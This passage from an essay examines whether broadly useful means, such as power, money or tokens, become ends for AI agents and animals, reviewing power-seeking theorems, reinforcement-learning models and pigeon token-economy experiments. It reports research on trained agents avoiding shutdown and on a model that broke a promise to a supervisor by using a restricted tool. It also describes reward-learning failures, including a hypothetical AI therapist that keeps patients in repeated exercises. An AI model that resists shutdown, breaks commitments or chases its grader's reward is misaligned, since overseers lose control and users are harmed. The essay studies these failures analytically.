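His negative result also assumes that we know almost nothing about the goals. If we specify a distribution over the goals, we can calculate which option an agent is more likely to choose, as we did for the doors. For an agent trained on a known set of tasks, we could use those tasks as the distribution and measure how much a means raises the agent's success on each one. The result would describe the breadth of the means for that agent, and could differ for an agent with other tasks.

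### Does useful mean pursued?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that theorems like these establish much less than people have inferred from them. He separated the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those means. He wrote that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support fears of a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI agents will pursue power so strongly that they accept permanently disempowering humanity.

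Tarsney partly answers this by arguing that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect it to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so such agents might still be more likely on balance to seek power. But developers deliberately train their systems to have some preferences and not others, so we do know something about those preferences. Thorstad's objection seems right about catastrophe. It does less damage to the breadth hypothesis, which requires agents to use broad means often, but not regardless of the consequences. People spend most of their working lives earning money, for example, even if they would never rob a bank.

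Thorstad also attacked the way Turner and colleagues count goals. Suppose we replace the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that going there is the best choice for most goals. Then we could make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. But then we can learn little about whether agents will choose an option by counting the states it contains, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

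A defender could answer that we should count only differences that matter for plausible goals. The difference between a cured patient and a dead one matters for many goals, while the difference between one imaginary sheep and the next matters for hardly any. I think this answer is right, but it means that, as with the three brands of coat, we can't predict what agents will do without assumptions about what they want.

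Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have ended up with. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. The theorems don't cover how agents come to have their goals, so they can't be used to work out which rearrangements are realistic.

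### What changes when agents are trained

Two later papers try to bring the theorems closer to real training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents need not be optimal to tend to seek power, as long as their choices are "retargetable". Roughly, this means that whenever some setting makes an agent choose from a small set of outcomes, we can rearrange the setting to make it choose from a larger set.

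Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. A fruit is best in four of them, so survival is the best choice in two-thirds of the cases. But an agent that ignores the values and picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two-thirds of the time. Choosing the larger set of outcomes more often therefore doesn't show that an agent wants anything, let alone that it wants to survive for its own sake.

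Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which players collect keys, swords and other items. Leaving the first room makes far more endings possible than staying in it, so leaving is better for most goals. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, was too poor at exploring to get out of the room, whatever reward it was given. Better algorithms can find the exits, and Turner and Tadepalli expect increasingly capable ones to be easier to retarget. This suggests that the same means can become broader for an agent as the agent becomes more capable.

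A trained agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore considered every goal that would have made the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level might learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level, and both goals fit its behaviour in training.

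They then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that if it carries on, it can reach n states that it can return to repeatedly, and that it is patient enough to value those later visits. If its goal favours shutdown, shutdown must have a higher value than any of those n states. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of those states gives a goal that favours carrying on. Training can't have ruled this goal out, because the agent never visited any of these states in training. There are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal, so at least n goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown. With three such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least 3/4 of the goals, the same fraction as for the wide door.

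This partly answers Thorstad, because training narrows down the goals. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent picks up one of the remaining goals at random, which he doubts. A trained system might generalise more sensibly than that, or worse. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the new situation leads to no state the agent has seen before, which seems less plausible for agents trained on a wide variety of tasks.

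Even if we grant these assumptions, Bostrom's point about survival still holds, and the agent need not value survival for its own sake. Similarly, standing behind the wide door has high POWER because of where the agent can go next, but R(s), the reward for standing there, can be zero. For standing there to become an end, R(s) would have to rise, as the number for the fridge does in Rigoli's example.

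These theorems help us predict which means agents will find useful and choose, but they don't link breadth to intrinsic value. When goals are drawn at random, as they are in most of the theorems, the state behind the wide door is no more likely to have a high R(s) than the state behind the narrow one. A link would have to come from something the theorems leave out, such as how agents learn what to value.

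## How could reward in many contexts make a means valuable in general?

An agent that learns by trial and error comes to value the situations that lead up to a reward, even if nobody rewards those situations directly. If that value carries over from one task to another, a means that helps with many tasks could gain a context-general value, which is a learned value that applies whatever the task.

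### How value moves back from a reward

The best-known account of the first step is temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final result. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains it with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made, whereas a conventional method makes no correction until Saturday's weather is known.

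*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the simplest version of the rule:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

V(Sₜ) is the agent's current estimate of the value of its situation, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward it gets on the next step, and V(Sₜ₊₁) is its estimate for the situation it reaches. The discount rate γ works as it does in the formula for POWER. The part in brackets is the error, the gap between the old prediction and a slightly better informed one. The step size α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects each time.

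Take the language-model agent that has to repair a program. It looks for a password, finds it, logs in and makes the repair, which earns a reward of 1. Nothing else earns anything. If α is 1/2, γ is 1 and every estimate starts at zero, the first three attempts go like this:

| | Looking for the password | Has the password | Logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attempt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
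| After attempt 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After attempt 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first attempt, only the last situation, being logged in, gains value, because only it is directly followed by a reward. On the second, the agent goes from having the password, worth 0, to being logged in, worth 0.5, and raises the password's value by half the difference, to 0.25. After the third attempt, the password is worth 0.5, although finding it has never been directly followed by a reward.

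With enough attempts all three values approach 1. If γ were 0.9 instead, they would approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so a means further from the reward would end up with less. (A method that waits for the final result would have raised all three to 0.5 on the first attempt. The means gains value either way.)

Once a situation has a value, it can act as a reward. An agent that already values being logged in will learn to value a new way of logging in, even on an attempt where it never reaches the repair. Hartley's claim that the pleasures of riches, honours, power and learning transfer to one another looks like an early description of this process. The same process could also explain why Parkinson's rats pressed a lever that produced only a cue.

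In the simplest version of the method, the agent keeps a separate value estimate for each situation, and having a password while repairing a program is a different situation from having one while booking a flight. A password that helped with a hundred tasks would have a hundred separate values and no general one. Its usefulness across tasks can make it valuable in general only if what the agent learns in one task changes its predictions in others. Neural networks usually generalise in this way, because they use many of the same weights for every task.

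### A model with a shared weight

A small model shows what such sharing could do. It is an illustration, and no real network is this simple.

Suppose an agent predicts that a means is worth u + cᵢ in context i, where the weight u is shared by every context and cᵢ applies only in context i. All the weights start at zero. Whenever a prediction in context i is wrong, the agent changes u and cᵢ by the same small amount in the direction that reduces the error. This method is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and it continues until every prediction is correct.

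Because each change to a context weight comes with an equal change to u, u always equals the sum of the context weights. Suppose the means pays 1 in all k contexts. The context weights then all end up equal, so u = k × cᵢ. The predictions have to fit, so u + cᵢ = 1. Together these give

u = k/(k + 1)

With one context, u is 0.5. The agent can't tell whether the means is good in general or only in that context, so it splits the credit evenly between u and the context weight. With nine contexts, u is 0.9. The weight for a tenth context is still zero before the agent encounters it, so the agent predicts that the means will be worth 0.9 there.

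Variety can matter more than frequency for a reason that neither Hartley nor Mill gave. However often the agent uses the means in a single context, u stops at 0.5, because once the prediction is accurate, there is no error left to learn from.

Now suppose the means is available in n contexts but pays 1 in only k of them and nothing in the rest. The n predictions must add up to k. They also add up to n × u plus the sum of the context weights, which is (n + 1) × u. So

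u = k/(n + 1)

If the means leads to reward in nine contexts out of ninety, u is 9/91, or about 0.1. The context weights are about 0.9 where the means is useful and about −0.1 where it isn't. The agent predicts correctly in all ninety contexts, but it has learned that the means is useful in certain contexts rather than good in general.

Both agents found nine uses for the means, but it became about nine times as valuable in general for one as for the other. General value therefore depends on the share of contexts in which the means is rewarded as well as the count. A means rewarded in 45 of 90 contexts has a u of 0.49, slightly less than one rewarded in the only context the agent knows. The count matters much only when it is small, since going from nine useful contexts out of nine to ninety out of ninety raises u from 0.9 to 0.99.

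An agent comes to value a means less when the means is present but useless. If the other 81 tasks had contained no password, the agent would have learned nothing about passwords from them, and u would have stayed at 0.9. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't teach an agent to discriminate unless some of the tasks offer the means when it doesn't help.

In the model, breadth raises u only if the size of the rewards is held fixed, which is awkward for the breadth hypothesis. When rewards differ in size, u is their sum divided by n + 1. If one context gives a reward of 9 and eight others give none, u is again 0.9, so a means with one very rewarding use gets the same general value as one with nine ordinary uses.

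How much this carries over to real learners depends on two assumptions. The first is that the shared weight and the context weights have the same learning rate. If the rate for the context weights is ten times as high, u reaches only 0.47 even when the means is useful in all nine contexts. The second is that the weights start at zero. An inborn liking for a means, or a favourable impression of money that a language model got from reading about it, would be a starting value above zero. With a starting value of 1, nine contexts in which the means is useless would lower u to 0.1.

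*Physics of RL*, a post that builds toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, formalises a similar intuition. Training in diverse environments may favour patterns of thought that apply everywhere, if what the agent learns in one environment transfers to the others. Experiments with tokens test whether this transfer happens in animals, and a training experiment could test whether it happens in AI.

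### Why a learned value is not yet an end

The weight u only predicts that reward will follow, so even a high u doesn't make the means an intrinsic goal.

If the reward stops and learning continues, the value fades. Suppose repairs stop earning reward after all three values in the table have reached 1. With the same step size, the values fall at the rate they rose. After three unrewarded attempts, being logged in is worth 0.125, having the password 0.5, and looking for it 0.875. Looking for the password, the earliest step, is still worth 1 after two failures, so a short persistence test could miss the decline.

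In the shared-weight model, how much value fades depends on where the payoff stops and where the agent keeps training. For the agent with nine useful contexts, u returns to zero if the payoff stops in all nine. If it stops in one and the agent keeps training in all of them, u falls only to 0.8, and the agent learns a single exception. If it stops in one and the agent trains only there, u falls to 0.4, and the predictions for the other eight contexts fall from 1 to 0.5, although nothing has changed in them.

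A broadly useful means can therefore stop leading to reward in one context and keep most of its general value. An agent that then pursues it in a new context is making a reasonable guess, because the means still leads to reward in almost every context the agent has encountered. An observer might mistake this for attachment to the means itself.

Once learning stops, further experience can't lower the value an agent has stored for a means. This is usually true of released language models, because developers fix their weights before release. Such an agent might keep gathering a means that will never lead to reward again, and an observer could find this hard to tell from wanting it for its own sake.

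It doesn't have to go that way, though. A reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* compares two networks that choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left lever. If we then fix its weights and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. We can train a recurrent network, which has a kind of memory, with its recent rewards as an input. After a switch, it chooses the wrong lever about five times and then changes over, even though its weights are also fixed.

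Language models also take account of what has happened earlier in a task, so a model with fixed weights won't necessarily keep pursuing the same means. It probably matters whether, during training, the agent encountered means that stopped leading to reward. If it did, it could have learned to notice when a means no longer works and stop pursuing it.

An agent that plans may not need stored values. A person who is told that their food has been moved can go straight to the new place, whereas an animal that relies on stored values first has to find the old place empty a few times. Likewise, a planner that learns that a password no longer works has no leftover value to unlearn. Broad usefulness gives such an agent a reason to choose a means often, but not to store a value for it.

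Planning takes effort, however, and the same reply notes that an agent can save some of it by following simple rules of thumb instead. A rule such as "get money when you can" saves the most effort when the means is broadly useful, because the rule is then nearly always right. So breadth might lead even an agent that can plan to store a value for the means. The rule would still be a shortcut, and the agent could drop it whenever it reconsidered. An agent that never reconsidered would be in much the same position as the people who earned more chocolates than they could eat.

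### Does reward itself become the goal?

So far we have treated reward as what the agent is trying to get and everything else as a way to get it. Alex Turner, the first author of the work on POWER, thinks trained agents usually aren't trying to get reward. In his view, reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, and this shapes what the agent comes to value.

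His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone". Hardly any of these thoughts were about reward. Likewise, if a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin, the AI may come to care about binning rubbish. If it later finds out about the button, its present values give it a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn it into an AI that cares about buttons and leaves rubbish lying around.

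If Turner is right, credit assignment does not distinguish ends from means. "Find the password" and "repair the program" both came before the reward, so the agent could come to pursue either one directly. Training might even strengthen a broad means more than the ends it serves, because the means comes before reward in many tasks and each end in only one. I think this supports the breadth hypothesis better than anything in temporal-difference learning does, because here training strengthens the pursuit of the means and not only a prediction about it.

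Turner noticed that the argument applies at least as well to reward. Tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets could all reinforce thoughts about getting reward, while the skills specific to each task are reinforced only in that task. Within training, pursuing reward is useful in every context, so it is as broadly useful as a means can be.

One objection to Turner's view is that it doesn't cover all agents. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly without building a model of the world. But some agents plan for reward, such as AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching possible moves for those with the best expected result. One contributor to the discussion about levers argued that any AI capable enough to worry about will plan too, and that Turner's conclusion therefore won't apply to it.

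A policy-gradient method can train the recurrent network. Although this method contains no plan to seek reward, the trained network tracks reward closely and switches levers when the reward moves. So we can't infer an agent's goal from the kind of rule that trained it.

Other critics argue that training should favour an agent that cares about reward over one that cares about rubbish, because the first will score higher whenever the two behave differently in training. Turner replies that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet people want plenty of other things. The argument also doesn't apply where the two agents behave alike. As *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out, people have predicted that AIs will seek reward, that they will pick up a patchwork of context-dependent habits, and that they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals.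 All three predictions rest on the same fact, that an AI with the predicted motivation would do well in training. As with the coin in CoinRun, we can't tell from a good training record which of them is true.

In 2022, Turner doubted that thoughts about reward would arise early enough in training to be strengthened. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so those thoughts can arise from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an agent that mainly pursues its reward signal.

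*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader (whatever scores its answers) would reward.

Researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies wrote compact loops measures how far the model follows the grader over the other authority. This gap tended to grow from the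 early versions to the late ones. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader.

The effect went beyond coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

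These results count against any strong claim that training leaves agents indifferent to reward. They are also what we would expect if breadth matters, since the grader's approval helps in every training task. But approval is also the most frequent means in those tasks and the closest to the reward, so the results can't separate the effect of breadth from the effects of frequency and closeness. They also don't show that approval is an intrinsic goal. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to its weights, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish the two.

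### When people's means get into the reward

Everything above assumes that the reward is for the end and that the means gains value from it. But a means can also be rewarded directly, because developers often train a reward function on people's choices, and people often choose things as means.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will cook her more of them.

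To find out how much harm such a mistake can do, they built an example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal (the means) has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal (the end) has a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the means with a small probability ε at each step. From the means, it can stay for as long as it likes or go straight to the end, which sends it back to the common state.

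Say M is 20 and ε is 1/100, so that the agent waits about a hundred steps for each chance. Its best policy is to keep moving, which earns about 0.19 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward function has one mistake and gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under that function, staying at the means earns 1 per step and moving on earns only 0.21. The agent stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

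The mistake doesn't always matter. If ε is 1/15, the end comes up often enough that moving on earns 1.24 per step even by the mistaken measure, so the agent still behaves as it should.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake in general as a learned reward that mixes true reward with value. Apart from shifting and rescaling, the learned reward equals (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value function and β is the degree of confusion. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

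They also show how value can be mistaken for reward. A common method for learning rewards shows people two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, but people also care about where a clip ends. Suppose they judge by reward plus the value of the final state, and each pair of clips shows two possible next steps from the same state. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant.

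In the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the true reward is 0 for the common state, −1 for the means and 20 for the end. The learned rewards, measured relative to the common state, are about 0, 16.8 and 18.9. The means has nearly as high a learned reward as the end because the end is one step away. An agent trained on these rewards stays at the means, even though the smaller mistake did no harm in the same setting. With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and value instead.

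An environment is sensitive to this confusion when it has states with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and states with high value but low reward that it can visit as often as it likes. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. It kept earning learned reward there, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

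They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function trained on therapists' transcripts might reward the short exercises. A cured patient would leave and the AI would get no more reward, so it might have the patient repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

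In a third case, a user wants an agent to shut down. If the learned reward also covers steps towards shutting down, the agent has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. By the definitions used here, self-preservation is still a means, because the agent stays on only to collect the reward for the steps. If anything has become an end, it is taking those steps.

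Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for real reward functions. The ladder is good evidence, though only from a game, that something similar happens in practice.

A means that gets its value this way should keep it, because the reward function itself rewards the means and so the agent's predictions are right every time. In Rigoli's terms, the fridge has a number of its own. By contrast, when a password stops leading to repairs, its learned value declines because the agent's predictions keep turning out wrong. The agent still may not want the means for its own sake, since Turner's doubts about whether agents want what they are rewarded for apply here too. But further training will keep strengthening the pursuit of the means.

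One possible remedy is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a robot that should reach treasure in the corner of a grid. People prefer a path that heads towards the treasure to one that heads away, even if neither gets there. The usual method can explain this only by putting reward along the route. Marklund and Van Roy proposed a method in 2024 that lets people's choices depend on where a path ends as well as on the reward along it, and learns reward and value separately. But separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in the three-state example a slight confusion between them was enough to cause the problem.

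Broad usefulness doesn't explain any of these cases. The ladder leads to one key, and the top rung became attractive because it was close to a large reward and easy to stay on. Broad usefulness could matter if developers train one reward function on people's choices across many tasks. People would often approve of an assistant that gathers information or secures access before it starts work, and a reward function with something like a shared weight could learn to value these steps in general. It would then reward them in new tasks where they are no use to anyone.

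## Do animals and people value what can buy many things for its own sake?

B. F. Skinner thought they do, and proposed a reason. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he described a hungry pigeon that gets food each time a light comes on. The light becomes a reward that the pigeon will work to turn on, but it quickly loses this power if the food stops. Skinner called a learned reward "generalized" if it has been paired with more than one basic reward. He argued that we can control a man with food only when he is hungry, but with money at almost any time, because he almost always lacks something it can buy.

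Suppose an animal is hungry half the time and, independently, thirsty half the time. A token that buys only food is worth working for half the time, and one that buys food or water is worth working for three-quarters of the time. If a token met five such needs, it would be worth working for 31/32 of the time, or about 97%. Someone watching the animal work for that token could easily conclude that it wanted tokens for their own sake, although each time it was working for something it lacked. To tell the difference, the observer would have to check whether the animal still works for the token in the other 3% of the time, when it has none of the five needs.

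Skinner wrote that people speak of a "love of money" as if it were like hunger, but money is too recent for anyone to have inherited a need for it. He also claimed that generalized rewards eventually keep working even when the basic rewards no longer follow. People play games of skill for the sake of playing, and a miser may starve rather than part with his money. In a later book, *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, he repeated that money rewards people even when they don't exchange it for anything.

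If breadth explains this, a token that buys several things should keep its power longer after it stops buying them than a token that buys only one. Skinner's examples can't show whether this is true, because he gave other reasons why people might persist, and neither depends on how many things the reward leads to. Attention from other people is hard to detect, so the rewards for seeking it come irregularly, and he held that irregular rewards make behaviour persistent. Money has a definite physical form, so people can tell exactly what they did to earn it.

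### Pigeons with three currencies

For decades hardly anyone tested Skinner's idea on animals. In 1936 Wolfe gave chimpanzees yellow poker chips that bought water and black ones that bought peanuts, and they generally chose the chip for whichever one they had been deprived of. But no chip bought both. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (2014), added a token that pigeons could exchange for either food or water.

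One experiment tested six pigeons in a chamber with a food panel at one end and a water panel at the other. The tokens were small lights. A green light bought food, a red light bought water, and a white light bought either. Pecking one key earned tokens, and pecking another opened a period in which the bird could spend them.

In one experiment the birds were thirsty but had free food in their home cages. When only the water panel offered tokens, a bird could earn a red or a white one with a single peck, and either could be exchanged for the same 0.8 millilitres of water. On average the birds earned 3.65 white tokens for every red one. Four of the six tended to prefer white, but the ratio ranged from about ten white tokens per red one to nearly three red tokens per white one.

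The birds may have preferred white tokens just because those tokens led to water more often in these sessions. When only the food panel offered tokens, a bird could get water only by earning a white token there and walking across the chamber to spend it. Over a whole session, white tokens therefore led to water in two situations and red tokens in only one. The preference otherwise looks like good evidence for breadth, because the white tokens' extra use was almost worthless to birds with free food, and they spent 92% of their white tokens on water.

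Alternatively, the number of situations may have mattered. Rigoli has proposed, as an alternative to Skinner's hypothesis, that a cue gains more value if it predicts a reward in several contexts, even if the reward is always the same. Money should then matter more to someone who spends it in several town markets than to someone who spends it in one. The shared-weight model makes a similar prediction. Nobody has tested Rigoli's proposal systematically, and Rigoli judges that Skinner's hypothesis has modest support at best.

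The preference for white tokens was not stable, either. In a second experiment, the same birds did not consistently prefer any kind of token when each kind required one peck.

DeFulio and colleagues then raised the price of some tokens and left the others at one peck. In all 11 comparisons, demand for white tokens was less sensitive to price than demand for specific tokens. Hungry birds stopped earning specific tokens at 25 pecks, but in some cases the price of white tokens had to reach 100 pecks before the birds cut back as much.

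The layout of the chamber may also explain this. While only the water panel was working, a hungry bird could get food only with white tokens, so it had to pay the higher price or wait. When the specific tokens became expensive, birds could use cheap white ones instead on both panels. A bird would therefore have had reason to pay more for white tokens even if it did not value them for their own sake.

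Tan and Hackenberg used six new birds and a much wider range of prices in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (2015). They estimated how many rewards the birds would take at the lowest price and how high the price could go before the birds cut back sharply. They also raised the price after every reward within a session to see when each bird would give up.

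| Token buys | Rewards taken at the lowest price | Price at which birds cut back sharply (standardised) | Last price paid when it rose after every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 721 | 331 | 280 |
| Food or water | 1,009 | 215 | 207 |
| Water | 91 | 99 | 214 |

General tokens rank first only when their price is low, which is unsurprising because the birds then had to use them to get all their food and water. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. When the birds could choose between two kinds of token at the same price, they preferred food tokens to general tokens, and general tokens to water tokens.

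The preference for food tokens makes sense, even though a general token could buy everything a food token could, because spending a general token took an extra peck to choose between food and water. A bird that wanted food therefore did slightly better with a food token and needed general tokens only for water. When the alternative was food tokens, the birds spent most of their general tokens on water, and when the alternative was water tokens, they spent most of them on food. A general token was worth what it added to the other token on offer, and nothing in the results suggests that the birds valued its two uses beyond that.

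### When food is free

In these experiments the tokens always bought something the birds needed. In *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons* (2017), Andrade and Hackenberg changed that for four of the birds from the 2014 study.

The birds got all their food and water by spending tokens in a daily 90-minute session. When every token took five pecks to earn, three birds earned mostly general tokens and the fourth earned mostly specific ones. Counting this study and the earlier one together, Andrade and Hackenberg found a preference for general tokens in 32 of the 40 conditions where both kinds took the same number of pecks. That is a more favourable summary than DeFulio and colleagues gave of their own results. When tokens on one panel took ten times as many pecks (twenty times for one bird), the birds earned general tokens on the other panel and used those instead,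 which kept their intake of food and water at 77% of its usual level.

When the researchers then provided free food and water in the home cages, the birds' average earnings fell from 236 tokens a session to 44. The birds were still earning tokens at the end of conditions that lasted 14 to 41 sessions, so slow unlearning is unlikely to explain why they continued.

Those 44 tokens don't necessarily show that the birds had come to want tokens for their own sake, because the tokens still bought food and water, and the birds spent them, mostly on food. A pigeon shut in a box for an hour and a half may want some grain even if there is plenty at home. DeFulio and colleagues had noticed that their birds sometimes bought things they could get free outside the session, but rarely when a token took more than one peck to earn.

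Two further conditions help to separate the value of the tokens from the value of what they buy. In one, the birds could still earn tokens but could not exchange them. Within a few sessions every bird was earning very few, whether or not it had free food at home. In the other, pecking still led to food and water, but the token lights no longer came on. The birds, which had free food at home at this point, still pecked at 78% of their previous rate. If they had wanted tokens for their own sake, removing the tokens should have reduced their pecking more than removing the exchange did.

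Andrade and Hackenberg warn against drawing strong conclusions from the missing lights, because other signals, such as a flashing key just before the food, stayed in place and may have served the same function as the tokens. The collapse in earnings may also overstate how much value the tokens had lost. Rigoli points out that animals that stop responding to a cue in one chamber often respond to it again in another, although nobody knows whether this holds for things animals work to get. Still, on the persistence test as Andrade and Hackenberg ran it, the pigeons' tokens look like means.

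The breadth hypothesis predicts that when food becomes free, the number of general tokens a bird earns should fall by a smaller percentage than the number of specific ones. Suppose a bird earned 160 general tokens and 40 food tokens a session while it depended on them, and 32 and 8 once food was free. It would still prefer general tokens, but both kinds would have fallen by 80%, so breadth would have made no difference. A result more like 40 and 4 would support the hypothesis. Andrade and Hackenberg report that every bird kept its earlier preference when food was free, including the one that preferred food tokens, as we would expect if both kinds fell about equally. They did not test whether one kind fell more than the other, and with only four birds they would probably have missed a small difference.

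In an older experiment, a flashing light that had been paired with both food and water kept influencing animals that were neither hungry nor thirsty. But the experiment used single sessions of five trials, too few to rule out slow unlearning.

A means might also keep its value after it stops being useful because it is remote from any basic reward, even if it has few uses. In an experiment by Rescorla that Rigoli describes, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After the experimenters spoiled the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Money, too, is several steps away from most of the things people enjoy. But Rescorla's animals only reacted to the tone, and nobody has checked whether animals would work to hear it after the food had lost its value.

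### Choosing tokens and saving them

Traxler (2018) ran a similar comparison with people in *Evaluation of Generalized and Specific Token Reinforcement*, a master's thesis at Western Michigan University. One kind of token could be exchanged for salty snacks, another for food and drink from a small marketplace, and a third for money on a gift card. Participants chose between two kinds at a time and worked for tokens as the amount of work required increased. On both measures, they valued the more general tokens more.

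This result is clearer than any from the pigeons, and the breadth of use did vary. But a person who would rather have a sandwich than crisps has an ordinary reason to prefer the marketplace token, and a gift card also leaves time to decide. The higher value could be only the extra value Simmel attributed to keeping options open. The tokens bought things throughout, so the results don't show whether anyone would have wanted them otherwise. People also don't always favour the broader means. They judge a means less effective for one goal when it also serves others, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

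Hoarding is not clear evidence that a token has become an end, because pigeons save up even tokens that buy only one thing, and doing so saves effort. DeFulio and colleagues found that birds with food-only or water-only tokens collected more of them before spending when it took more pecks to open a spending period. If opening the period takes 100 pecks and earning a token takes one, a bird that spends its tokens one at a time makes 101 pecks per reward, while a bird that saves up ten makes 11 per reward (not counting the peck that exchanges each token).

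*Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* (2026) examined such saving in more detail in six pigeons whose tokens bought only food. The number of tokens they saved depended more on the work needed to earn tokens and reach an exchange, and on the size of the token payments, than on the price of food in tokens or the number of free tokens they received. The work of earning and exchanging tokens can therefore lead an animal to hoard tokens that have only one use, even though it may not value them for their own sake.

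### Money as a tool and as a drug

A person's savings are harder to interpret, because money has so many uses that an experimenter can't remove them all. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, asked how people could have come to want money so strongly. Unlike hunger and sexual desire, the desire for money didn't help our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and other animals don't have it. Like Skinner, they thought that money, at about 3,000 years old, was too recent for people to have evolved a desire for it. People who move from a society without money to one that has it also learn to use it quickly.

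Lea and Webley compared two explanations of why people want money. According to Tool Theory, people want it only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for other things. If they also use it to show off or to feel protected, the tool just has more uses. According to Drug Theory, money appeals to people somewhat as saccharin does, which tastes sweet like sugar but provides no nourishment. Similarly, a male grayling butterfly will chase a cardboard disc that sufficiently resembles a female. Lea and Webley suggest that money triggers instincts that evolved for other purposes, including instincts for trading, which grew out of the exchange of favours, and for playing with objects.

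Tool Theory treats money as an instrumental goal, while Drug Theory allows it to be closer to an intrinsic one. People who know that saccharin has no calories still want it, some for that very reason, so it easily passes the persistence test. But neither saccharin nor the cardboard disc became attractive by being useful. If Drug Theory is right, people could love money for itself even if its broad usefulness had little to do with it. Broad usefulness might still contribute, because a thing that everyone accepts in trade could excite a trading instinct more than a thing few people want.

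Lea and Webley reviewed research on money and concluded that Tool Theory alone does not explain several findings, but that Tool Theory and Drug Theory together do. Hartley's observation about gold, silver and notes would fit their view, because the three look and feel different, and an instinct for handling objects could respond to those differences.

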